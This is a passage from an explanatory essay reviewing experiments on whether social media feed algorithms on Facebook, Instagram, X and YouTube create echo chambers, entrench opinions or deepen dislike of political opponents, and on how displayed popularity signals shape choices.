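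How divided Facebook looks can also depend on what researchers classify. Nyhan and colleagues classified sources, so a conservative's holiday photographs count as like-minded content for a conservative relative. A companion study classified links to political news. Many of these links reached mainly conservatives or mainly liberals, according to Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, which carries the researchers' press release. Facebook can look more divided on this second measure, which leaves out personal posts such as the photographs.

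The biggest source of confusion is that studies measure different things: what an algorithm recommends, what people choose to watch, or whether watching changes their minds. Liu and colleagues note that most work on YouTube concerns the first two, which can't show whether watching changes minds. Experiments that measure attitudes give little support to the claim that echo chambers and filter bubbles both deepen the ideological divide, which the vaccine paper treats as established.

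### Nine articles for and one against

Suppose a town is debating whether closing a street to cars would help the shops on it. The evidence is evenly split, with as many good articles for the claim as against it. A reader starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. Each article for the claim doubles the odds and each article against it halves them. After five of each, the reader would be back at 1 to 1. But the feed shows nine articles for and one against, so the reader's odds become

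2⁹ × ½ = 256 to 1

or a probability of 99.6%.

Doubling the odds on a claim is the right response to an article that is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. That may describe an article picked at random, but not one that the feed picked because it favoured the claim. If the feed would have shown nine articles for the claim and one against whether or not the claim was true, the mix is not evidence about the claim, and a reader who knows how the feed selected the articles stays at 1 to 1.

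The first reader also treats the articles as independent. If all nine rely on the same survey of shopkeepers, they should count as one article, which the one opposing article would cancel out.

Most people are presumably somewhere between these two readers. A reader who distrusts the feed, and multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2 for each article instead of by 2, still ends up at 4.3 to 1, or 81%. To correct for personalisation, a reader has to know that the feed is personalised and also estimate what it left out.

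This changes what the reader believes. They may now vote for the closure, but they want thriving shops as much as before, so their preferences have not shifted.

Even a short-sighted recommender can produce such a feed. Suppose the reader clicks on 6% of the articles for the closure and 5% of those against, perhaps only because the articles for it have better photographs. Given a balanced list, the reader would open six articles for the closure for every five against. But a recommender that ranks by these click rates puts every article for the closure above every article against it, so the reader sees almost nothing but articles for the closure, despite being only slightly more interested in them.

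The one opposing article appears because recommenders show some items at random. The simple recommender that Rossi and colleagues modelled shows the less-clicked side with probability ε. With ε at 0.1, it would show, on average, nine articles from the more-clicked side for every one from the other. It benefits from any later change in the reader's clicks, as in the feedback loops already described, but it would rank the articles the same way if the reader's opinion never changed.

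Real feeds are rarely this one-sided. A post's topic, author and age also affect its score, so scores for the two sides overlap, and an opposing post can rank highly if it provokes replies.

### Changing the feed on Facebook and Instagram

Academics ran the largest tests with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. Meta paid the research costs but could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis.

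*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the chronological-feed experiment mentioned earlier, which included more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram. According to Scimex's figures, users with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those who kept the ranked feed. On Facebook, they saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their affective polarisation (dislike of political opponents as people) and their polarisation on issues did not change significantly.

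This experiment changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of one-sidedness. On Facebook, the chronological feed increased political content by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, and reduced uncivil content by 43%. Seeing more bad information may have cancelled out an effect of seeing more of the other side. A chronological feed also removes only the recommender's selection, so users still see posts from the people and Pages they chose.

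Nyhan and colleagues targeted one-sidedness directly in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For a randomly chosen half, they ranked all content from like-minded sources lower in the feed, whether or not it was political.

| Source of content | Ordinary feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

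The ratio of like-minded to opposing content fell from 2.6 to 1.3. Nyhan and colleagues found no visible effect on eight measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely people differ on a scale.) If people responded to their feeds as the first reader did, halving the ratio should have had a visible effect.

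The percentages make the change look larger than it was. The average participant saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143, and most of those posts were not political. If 7% to 14% were political, roughly the range in the two Facebook studies, the altered feed removed between four and seven like-minded political posts a day. Participants also still had television, friends and the rest of the internet. When they saw a like-minded post, they were more likely to react to it than users with the ordinary feed were, so their own choices offset a little of the reduction.

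Princeton's policy school (SPIA, 2023) describes a third experiment, in which a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months. This removed more than half of the political news from their feeds. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change, but they knew less about the news. Because the surveys detected this loss of knowledge, insensitive questions are a less likely explanation for the null results, although knowledge is probably easier to change than attitudes.

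A small effect could still have gone unnoticed, because the smallest change in affective polarisation that Nyhan and colleagues expected to detect was 0.019 standard deviations. A change of that size every three months would add up to 0.76 standard deviations over ten years. Nobody has shown that such effects accumulate, and they may well fade, but a three-month experiment is too short to show which happens.

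### A slanted copy of YouTube

Nyhan and colleagues made feeds less one-sided, partly because they thought it unethical to make them more one-sided. Liu and colleagues did make them more one-sided, on a site they had built to resemble YouTube and filled with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments.

In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next video from a menu of four. Some had balanced menus, with two videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and two on the other. The rest had menus slanted three to one towards the side of the last video. Participants watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes. They answered questions about the policy a week beforehand and again immediately afterwards.

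The slanted menus changed what people watched but barely changed their policy opinions. Most of the effects on opinions were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where the slanted menus made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05.

The fourth experiment tested rabbit holes. Participants watched a fixed sequence of minimum wage videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalating sequences changed opinions no more than the constant ones.

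Liu and colleagues describe their slanted algorithm as dramatically more slanted than the real one, but it didn't change people's viewing much. With slanted menus rather than balanced ones, liberals picked liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives picked them 12 points less often. Each person made four choices, so the difference was between a quarter and a half of one video per person. The slant was weak because each menu followed the last video chosen, so anyone who crossed to the other side got a menu slanted towards that side.

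Liu and colleagues cite the opening videos as evidence that they could have detected an effect. Among moderates with slanted menus, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. But this comparison involves a much bigger difference in viewing than the one between slanted and balanced menus. If people choose at random from slanted menus, the two groups differ by about two videos out of five, which is four times as much. The estimated effects of the opening video were two or three times the smallest effect that the experiments could reliably detect, so an effect a quarter as large would have been too small to detect reliably.

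The experiments are therefore good evidence that a short session with a moderately slanted recommender doesn't radicalise the average viewer. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the X experiment described earlier. About three-quarters of the 4,965 users normally used X's ranked feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers paid each person to use one of the two feeds, picked at random, for the seven weeks. Some users therefore switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept their usual feed.

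Turning on the algorithm moved users' opinions to the right. Users gave more priority to Republican issues, and became 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The overall shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events.

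Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on these opinions. The index moved 0.02 to the right, whereas it would have moved 0.12 to the left if switching off had undone the effect of switching on. This half of the experiment had about 3,760 participants, enough to detect a shift of 0.12.

Simple models of opinion drift don't predict this. In Rossi and colleagues' model, the influence of each article fades as new ones arrive. With the values they used, if a user had drifted to an opinion of 0.6 and then got a random feed, the remaining drift would shrink by 30% with every article, and nearly all of it would be gone within ten. Switching the recommender off should then change opinions about as much as switching it on.

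Their model has no followed accounts, but X's ranked feed shows people posts from accounts they don't follow, and some people then follow those accounts. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, 11.7% of the users who switched the algorithm on followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. The difference was clearest for conservative political activists. Since the chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, the new follows change that feed too. Users who had switched the algorithm on would have found 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than users who had never switched.

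When users choose to follow accounts that the recommender introduced, they still follow those accounts after switching to the chronological feed. The chronological feed therefore doesn't show long-standing users of the ranked feed what they would have seen without an algorithm.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that opinions changed. Gauthier and colleagues had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the users who began with the chronological feed, so the gap between 11.7% and 8.0% is about ten people. They also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same users, which would have directly tested whether the new opinions last.

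Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently from people who don't. Those who chose it were slightly older and more likely to have been to college. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for personality. Someone with a strong desire for control, for instance, might both avoid the ranked feed and respond to it unusually.

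### Why X and Meta gave different results

The experiments agree where they measured the same thing, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation or on which party people supported, whichever way they switched the algorithm. They did find effects on people's policy priorities and opinions about current events, which may be less fixed.

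The Meta studies included questions about issues and candidates, but Nyhan and colleagues scored the answers by how well they fitted a person's existing ideology. If a feed moved everyone slightly to the right, conservatives would score as more consistent and liberals as less consistent, so the average might not change. Gauthier and colleagues scored answers on a political scale from left to right, which would reveal such a shift.

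Duration doesn't explain the difference, since the experiment that found an effect was the shorter one. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 participants that changed even affective polarisation by altering how many hostile posts people saw. Longer exposure might still have effects that these studies were too short to detect.

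The algorithms on X and Facebook affected political content differently, and the difference probably matters. X's algorithm made conservative posts 20% more likely to appear and liberal posts 3% more likely, while it cut posts from news organisations by 58%. It raised the conservative share of political content for Democrats as well as for everyone else, so it didn't create a filter bubble in the usual sense, where the tilt follows what each user already believes. Facebook's algorithm showed people less political content than a chronological feed would have, so switching it off is quite a different treatment from switching off X's.

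X's tilt may predate Elon Musk, who had bought the company the previous year. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), which reports an experiment the company ran before he owned it, found a similar pattern. Twitter had kept nearly 2 million daily users on a chronological feed for comparison. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranked feed amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

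Prior exposure explains more than the other differences do. In the X experiment, the platform, duration and questions were the same for everyone, and switching the algorithm off still had no effect. Participants in the Meta experiments had also been using a ranked feed, sometimes for years, before it was changed. If the recommender had already affected whom they followed and what they thought, we should expect a null result.

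This explanation has two problems. If prior exposure had hidden the effect on Facebook, newer users should have responded more strongly, but Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that responses depended on how long people had been members. On X, the ranked feed is the default, so many of the people who switched it on had probably used it before, yet it still affected them. Perhaps their earlier exposure was brief, or the algorithm had changed since. The Meta experiments show that changing a ranked feed for three months did little to people who were used to it, but not how the feed affected those people when they first began using it.

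## Showing people what they will dislike

Whether adding posts from the other side fixes a one-sided feed depends largely on which posts are added. A recommender could show users plenty of opposing content and still leave them more attached to their own views, if it picked content they were sure to reject. For example, a supporter of gun control who sees ten insulting posts a day from gun owners is unlikely to warm to gun owners, although a researcher who only counted posts would call the feed balanced.

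This mechanism requires that ranking favour opposing content that users dislike, and that such content make them hold their original view more firmly. The evidence is fairly good for the first condition and much weaker for the second. People often confuse holding a view more firmly with disliking the people on the other side more.

### Hostility, weak arguments and unappealing advocates

Opposing content can repel a user through its tone, its reasoning or its author. Hostile posts insult or threaten the user's side. Weak arguments support the opposing view so poorly that the user can refute them. Unappealing advocates may argue well enough, but the user finds them so ridiculous or repugnant that agreeing with them would be embarrassing. A single post can combine all three.

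Each kind can raise engagement on the day the user sees it. People answer insults, correct bad arguments and make fun of fools, often by quoting the post to their own followers. A short-sighted recommender that puts a high weight on replies will therefore promote such posts, as it did with post B in the scoring example. It needs no information about whether the user agrees with a post, and it gets no extra reward if the user's opinion hardens.

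Showing users opposing content involves planning only if the recommender does it to harden their opinions, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender did. That recommender had to give up clicks at first, whereas a platform loses no engagement by showing a post that provokes fifty angry replies, so a feed full of annoying posts isn't evidence that the recommender plans.

### Do ranked feeds favour what people dislike?

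*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) compared two versions of the same people's Twitter feeds to find out what ranking adds. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet without knowing which feed it came from.

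The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, and the ranked political tweets were angrier by 0.75. The ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to their authors' political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier, because companies test their algorithms for whether users come back. Readers felt a little happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

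The users also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher than the chronological ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the ranked political tweets lower than the chronological political tweets (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's feed with what users say they care about. In September and October 2024, 715 American users answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and the protection of nature. A browser extension recorded their ranked and chronological feeds, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

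Users tended to follow accounts that shared their values, while the algorithm tended to amplify content that conflicted slightly with them. According to Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan* (2026), the correlation between users' values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.302, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a perfect mismatch. For content the algorithm amplified, it was −0.150.

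Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. They recorded what participants did on X over the next 24 hours (Petrova, 2026, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*). The posts people liked or reposted generally matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and those that Democrats replied to went slightly against their values on average.

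Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But in the weights that X published in 2023, one reply counted as much as 27 likes. If all the other interactions were likes, replies would have supplied

(6.8 × 27) / (6.8 × 27 + 93.2) = 66%

of the total score. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because some of the other interactions were reposts, which counted double. With the weights of August 2026, which make a reply worth ten likes, the same sum gives 42%. A recommender can therefore learn mostly from arguments even though its users spend most of their time approving of things.

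*Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from Stanford HAI, which helped fund the study, overstates the findings when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts were far more common than replies, and they went mostly to content that matched users' values. The problem that Epstein and colleagues describe comes from the weights given to each type of engagement.

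Their study was observational, so it can't establish that replies caused the mismatch. Another possible cause is that X's ranking favours the same kinds of posts for everyone. X amplified posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and it demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature. Gauthier and colleagues likewise found that X's ranking favoured conservative posts whatever the user's politics. In 2001, the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported that people in most countries rank caring for others near the top of their values and tradition near the bottom. A ranking that favours the same posts for everyone could therefore put the feed at odds with many users' values, regardless of what they replied to.

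Such a tilt might also explain why the mismatch was larger for Democrats. The researchers' own article in Fast Company Middle East, *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, reports that it was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, and attributes this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. Ziv Epstein was more cautious when he spoke to 404 Media, saying that there might be more right-wing content on X and that he would need to do more research to find out.

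Li and Gao interpret replies in nearly the opposite way. They class a reply as slow, considered engagement because writing one takes more effort than liking a post, and they propose that X hold a post back until its model predicts enough replies and quotes. Their data from the 2024 US election give this interpretation some support. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 46.4% of engagement on posts that linked to credible sources and 33.0% on posts that linked to dubious ones.

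Both findings could be correct, because a reply can take effort without expressing approval. Someone may think hard about how to tell a reputable newspaper that it is wrong. If both are correct, the proposed rule would hold back some links to bad sources but would also favour posts that start arguments, a drawback that Li and Gao's measure of credibility would not detect.

*From Detection to Characterization* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise Japanese ragebait, using 18,558 posts that a language model had labelled. Ragebait was more common in subjects such as party politics, gender and vaccines. It tended to spread faster than other posts, and its replies contained much more anger, fear and disgust. This fits the idea that annoying posts do well on X, but a post can spread quickly because users share it, because the algorithm promotes it, or both.

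### X's change to its reply predictor

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, says X has dealt with the problem. Responding to Epstein and colleagues' study on 18 August, he said that X had introduced its fifteenfold boost for predicted replies to friends' posts a month earlier, and that this had cut ragebait roughly tenfold. X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment.

Suppose a friend's post has a 1% chance of getting a reply from the user, and a stranger's provocation has a 5% chance. After the boost, the friend's post counts as if it had a 15% chance, so it scores higher than the provocation on this term. The fix makes sense because a reply to a friend is more likely to be conversation than argument.

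However, the boost doesn't help the system distinguish an angry reply from a friendly one. Strangers' posts stay in the same order relative to each other, so a stranger's provocation still ranks above another stranger's recipe. Ragebait should fall for users whose friends post enough to fill the top of the feed, and much less for users whose friends rarely post. Bier gave no figures for either group and did not explain how X had measured the tenfold fall. Epstein and colleagues collected their data almost two years before the change, so their results can't confirm or refute his claim.

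### Do opposing views make opinions firmer?

The backfire effect is the idea that people cling harder to a belief when someone contradicts it. Its most influential source is *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In their best-known experiment, students read a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. Some students read a version that also reported that inspectors had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely than those who had not to believe that Iraq had had such weapons.

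Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the same effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 participants and tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing partisan disputes where backfire seemed most likely. No correction reliably produced it. Participants generally accepted the facts, even those that were awkward for their own side.

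Nyhan and Reifler then worked with Wood and Porter on *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019), which tested corrections of false claims by Donald Trump. The corrections made his supporters' beliefs more accurate without changing how they felt about him. This makes it hard to argue that contradicting a factual belief usually strengthens it.

Opinions might change differently from factual beliefs, since no statistic can settle whether the death penalty is just. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. They found little or no sign that the information people read shifted their opinions in the opposite direction.

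The main contrary evidence comes from Twitter. In *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Democrats and Republicans to follow an automated account for a month. It reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative, by between 0.11 and 0.59 standard deviations depending on how closely they attended to it. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

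Bail's result doesn't contradict Wood and Porter's, because the participants read very different things. Wood and Porter's participants read corrections, which are short factual statements, usually in a neutral voice. Bail's got a month of partisan messages from prominent opponents, many of whom make their living by attacking the other party. But Bail and colleagues didn't compare hostile messages with polite ones, so we can't tell whether the Republicans were reacting to the tone, the arguments or the people making them.

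A field experiment on Facebook had a different outcome. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Ro'ee Levy randomly assigned users to be invited to follow several liberal or several conservative news outlets. People who got more news from the other side didn't change their political opinions, but they came to feel slightly less negative about the opposing party. The Facebook users whom Nyhan and colleagues switched to a less like-minded feed didn't become more extreme either.

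Opposing views therefore do not generally entrench opinions. The Republicans in Bail's experiment may be a real exception, and his test came closest to a feed of prominent opponents, but one such result is not enough to establish the effect. The mechanism also requires a recommender to select content because users will reject it, and none of these experiments used content selected that way.

### Weak arguments and inoculation

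Weak arguments may make an opinion firmer in a way that these experiments could not detect. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that a weak attack on a belief might help people resist stronger attacks later, much as a vaccine made from a weakened virus helps the body fight the real one.

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this on beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some students read arguments for such a belief, while others read arguments against it together with refutations. All of them later read a strong attack on the belief. The students who had read only supporting arguments lost much of their confidence in it, but those who had read the refuted attacks kept much more of theirs. In later experiments, this worked even when the strong attack used new arguments. McGuire thought this was because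 people who have never heard a belief challenged have neither the motive nor the practice to defend it.

A thread on X can supply both parts of this treatment. The recommender shows the user a weak argument because people reply to it, and the replies contain the refutation. The user may write one of these replies. If inoculation works here as it did in McGuire's experiments, the user will be harder to persuade when they later see a good argument for the same view.

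Inoculation makes a belief more resistant to later attack, but not necessarily more extreme. Bail, Levy and Nyhan and colleagues asked people where they stood after a change in what they saw. A user who opposed a wealth tax might report the same position after seeing twenty bad arguments for one, but be much less open to a good argument. Detecting this would require a second stage in which participants from both groups read the same strong argument.

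Most political opinions, however, differ from McGuire's examples. People have usually heard their opinions attacked many times, so a few more weak attacks may add little. And if nobody refutes a weak argument, it may persuade some readers.

Weak arguments can also mislead readers who reason sensibly. Suppose a reader thinks a view is as likely to be right as wrong, and that 30% of the posts defending a correct view are badly argued, compared with 60% of the posts defending a mistaken one. Each badly argued post defending the view then halves the reader's odds that it is right. After three such posts, the odds are 1 to 8, or about 11%.

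That would be a fair inference from three posts chosen at random. But if the feed picked the three worst out of hundreds, they would have been bad whether or not the view was right, and the reader should have stayed at 50%. The reader has a better excuse for this mistake than someone who sees only articles for one side, because the feed appeared to show what the other side had to say.

None of the platform studies classified posts by the quality of their arguments, so it isn't known whether recommenders favour weak arguments. They could do so without assessing arguments. If people reply less when they can't think of an answer, ranking by predicted replies would push good opposing arguments down.

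### The "clown attack" claim

In *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, trevor, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that people avoid ideas they associate with low-status people, so whoever controls a feed can keep the public away from an idea by making sure the people they see discussing it are fools. His examples include Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance and the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory, both of which he thinks became associated with right-wing "clowns".

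trevor puts his confidence that governments or intelligence agencies deliberately use this technique at more than 70%. He also thinks that platforms could discover such techniques automatically, with algorithms that try many combinations of posts on different people and shift towards whatever works.

In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen showed that students judged welfare proposals largely by which party supposedly supported them. Liberals backed a harsh policy if they believed Democrats favoured it, and conservatives backed a generous one if they believed Republicans did. Seeing a policy endorsed by people they dislike can presumably turn people against it too, though Cohen tested endorsements by parties, not by ridiculous individuals.

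The claim about governments is speculation. trevor cites no leaked document, experiment or witness to show that anyone arranged for clowns to adopt a view. His evidence is that some important ideas have had embarrassing supporters, but nearly every idea with enough supporters has some embarrassing ones. trevor acknowledges this, and says there are so many clowns that a deliberate attack is very hard to distinguish from noise. He thinks this would make the method attractive to attackers, but it is also a reason to be much less than 70% confident that any attack has taken place.

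trevor replies that the burden of proof should fall on those who think our minds are safe, as it would in computer security. That is a sensible rule for deciding on precautions. An engineer may fix a flaw before anyone has exploited it, but the flaw is not evidence that somebody did.

The lab-leak example also fits his theory badly. By 2023 the FBI had concluded with moderate confidence, and the US Department of Energy with low confidence, that a laboratory accident was the more likely origin of the pandemic. According to trevor, clown attacks can "completely deny access" to a thought, but the disreputable supporters of the lab-leak hypothesis did not prevent serious discussion of it, though they may have delayed it.

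Ordinary ranking is a simpler explanation for a feed full of preposterous people defending an unpopular view. A preposterous defender gets thousands of replies from people who enjoy mocking him, while a sober one gets few. A short-sighted recommender will therefore show the preposterous one to everybody, and the view may lose support as a result. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the recommender will do the same to the view's opponents if their preposterous defenders are as entertaining.

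### Dislike of opponents

People can come to dislike their political opponents more without changing their views on taxes or abortion. There is better evidence that feeds increase this dislike, called affective polarisation, than that they make opinions firmer. In Milli and colleagues' study, tweets from the ranked feed made readers feel worse about the other side than chronological tweets did, by 0.17 standard deviations. But readers reported this immediately after each tweet, so the feeling may not have lasted.

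The ten-day experiment on X mentioned earlier tested for a more lasting effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 under a new title. They used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds as they loaded. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party and support for political violence, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. After three days with the normal feed, some participants saw fewer hostile posts for a week and others saw more, while control groups kept the normal feed throughout.

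| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while reading, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Two degrees is a small change, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that feelings between American partisans took about three years to cool by that much. The participants reported their warmth the day after the experiment ended, and about three-quarters of them hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. The estimates are imprecise, and the true gain from removing hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The effect on anger had disappeared by the final survey, and nobody has checked how long the effect on warmth lasted.

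The posts that Piccardi and colleagues added were "attitudinally-aligned", meaning they shared the participant's politics. A Democrat would have seen other Democrats attacking Republicans. The other half of the experiment removed hostile posts from both sides, so it can't separate the effect of opponents' insults from the effect of allies' insults. The experiment was not designed to test what happens when a feed shows people posts from their political opponents, though its results are often cited as evidence about that.

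Milli and colleagues' data also suggest that allies' posts contribute to dislike of the other side. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they built a feed of the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side than Twitter's did, but about as many attacks on the other side. If opponents' insults were the main cause of dislike, readers should have felt better about their opponents after this feed than after Twitter's. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference. The finding is only suggestive, because they had few tweets to choose from and had not planned this analysis in advance, but it is consistent with the effect of the added posts in Piccardi's experiment.

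A recommender can therefore make people dislike their political opponents by showing them posts they enjoy. Giving users more of what they say they want would irritate them somewhat less, but it might not improve their opinion of the other party much.

It is less clear that platforms gain from this dislike. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, which is hard to reconcile with the extra hostility that Milli and colleagues found in the ranked feed. The difference may be due to the heavy weight Twitter's ranking gave to replies, or to a change in the algorithm between the two studies.

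Changing the number of hostile posts also had no significant effect on how often participants visited X, how long they stayed or how much they liked and reposted. However, participants who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group. With 529 participants, Piccardi and colleagues couldn't distinguish this doubling from chance. X has enough users to find out whether the difference is real, but has not published a comparison.

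## Signs of popularity and the fear of missing out

Posts in a feed usually appear with signs of how other people have responded, such as a count of likes, the names of friends who commented and a few of the replies. These signs can influence a user separately from the post itself. They are a kind of social proof, which is evidence of what other people think or do that a person takes as a reason to think or do the same.

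People respond to social proof for two reasons. It can give them information, as when a traveller picks the full restaurant over the empty one because the locals presumably know which is better. It can also show them what they stand to lose by staying away or disagreeing. An employee who thinks all his colleagues support a strike may keep his doubts to himself even though they are as strong as before.

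Experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch in the early 1950s help to separate information from pressure. He asked students which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The task was easy, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and sometimes they all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time. When they could write their answers privately, they conformed far less often, so pressure explained most of the effect.

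A like count mostly gives the user information, because nobody sees whether the user goes along with it. A notice that names the user's friends can also put pressure on the user to conform.

### Invented signals and selected ones

Fake signs of popularity can mislead people. Examples include bought followers, likes from automated accounts, and a shop's false claim that "12 people are looking at this." A platform can also mislead people with true signs of popularity by choosing which ones to show.

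Suppose a film trailer has 1,000 comments, and 50 of them (5%) call for the film to be withdrawn. The platform shows ten comments, eight of them from those 50. A reader who treats the ten as a fair sample will conclude that about 80% of commenters want the film withdrawn. If the platform had picked ten comments at random, the chance of getting eight or more from the 50 would be about one in a billion.

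To produce this display, the ranking has to be 76 times as likely to show a comment from the 50 (8 out of 50) as one from the rest (2 out of 950). A much smaller difference in engagement can produce this result, because the ranking takes only the ten highest scores. If angry comments tend to attract somewhat more replies, they can fill most of the ten places.

Invented signs of popularity are easier to expose than a misleading selection of real ones. An investigator can show that a follower doesn't exist, but all eight comments are real, and removing every fake account would leave the display unchanged. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned companies from buying or selling fake followers and views for commercial purposes, but it doesn't cover choosing real comments misleadingly.

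A recommender normally can't invent likes or comments, but it does choose what to show. By itself, it would therefore influence users by selecting which signs of popularity they see, while outsiders create most of the invented ones.

### Eight versions of the same music market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how much social proof affects what becomes popular. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

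In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than among people who chose without seeing the counts. The hits also differed from world to world. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by the choices of people who saw no counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later wrote in the *New York Times* that a song called "Lockdown", which ranked 26th for quality, came first in one world and 40th in another.

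A simple model shows how this can happen. Two equally good songs each start with one download, and each new visitor downloads one of them with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. If song A gets the next download, its share rises to two-thirds, and it is then twice as likely as song B to get the one after that. In this process, called a Pólya urn, song A's share eventually stabilizes, but it is equally likely to do so anywhere between 0 and 100%. If each song had started with ten downloads, song A's final share would be between 39% and 61% about two-thirds of the time. The first few downloads therefore affect the final shares far more than later ones do, and they are also the easiest to fake.

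Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first version each participant saw the songs in a random arrangement, and in the second they saw a list with the most downloaded songs at the top. The list made the results more unequal and less predictable. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to a stronger social signal, but people also tend to try whatever is at the top of a list, whether or not they care what others think. A list of the most popular songs is a very simple recommender, so the result matters for feeds whichever explanation is right.

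The counts in these experiments were true. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) inverted the true popularity ranking and showed the false version to some of the 12,207 participants. Over time, most songs' false popularity became real. However, the very best songs recovered, and participants who saw the inverted ranking downloaded fewer songs overall. A recommender trained to maximise downloads would therefore have had a reason to show the true counts.

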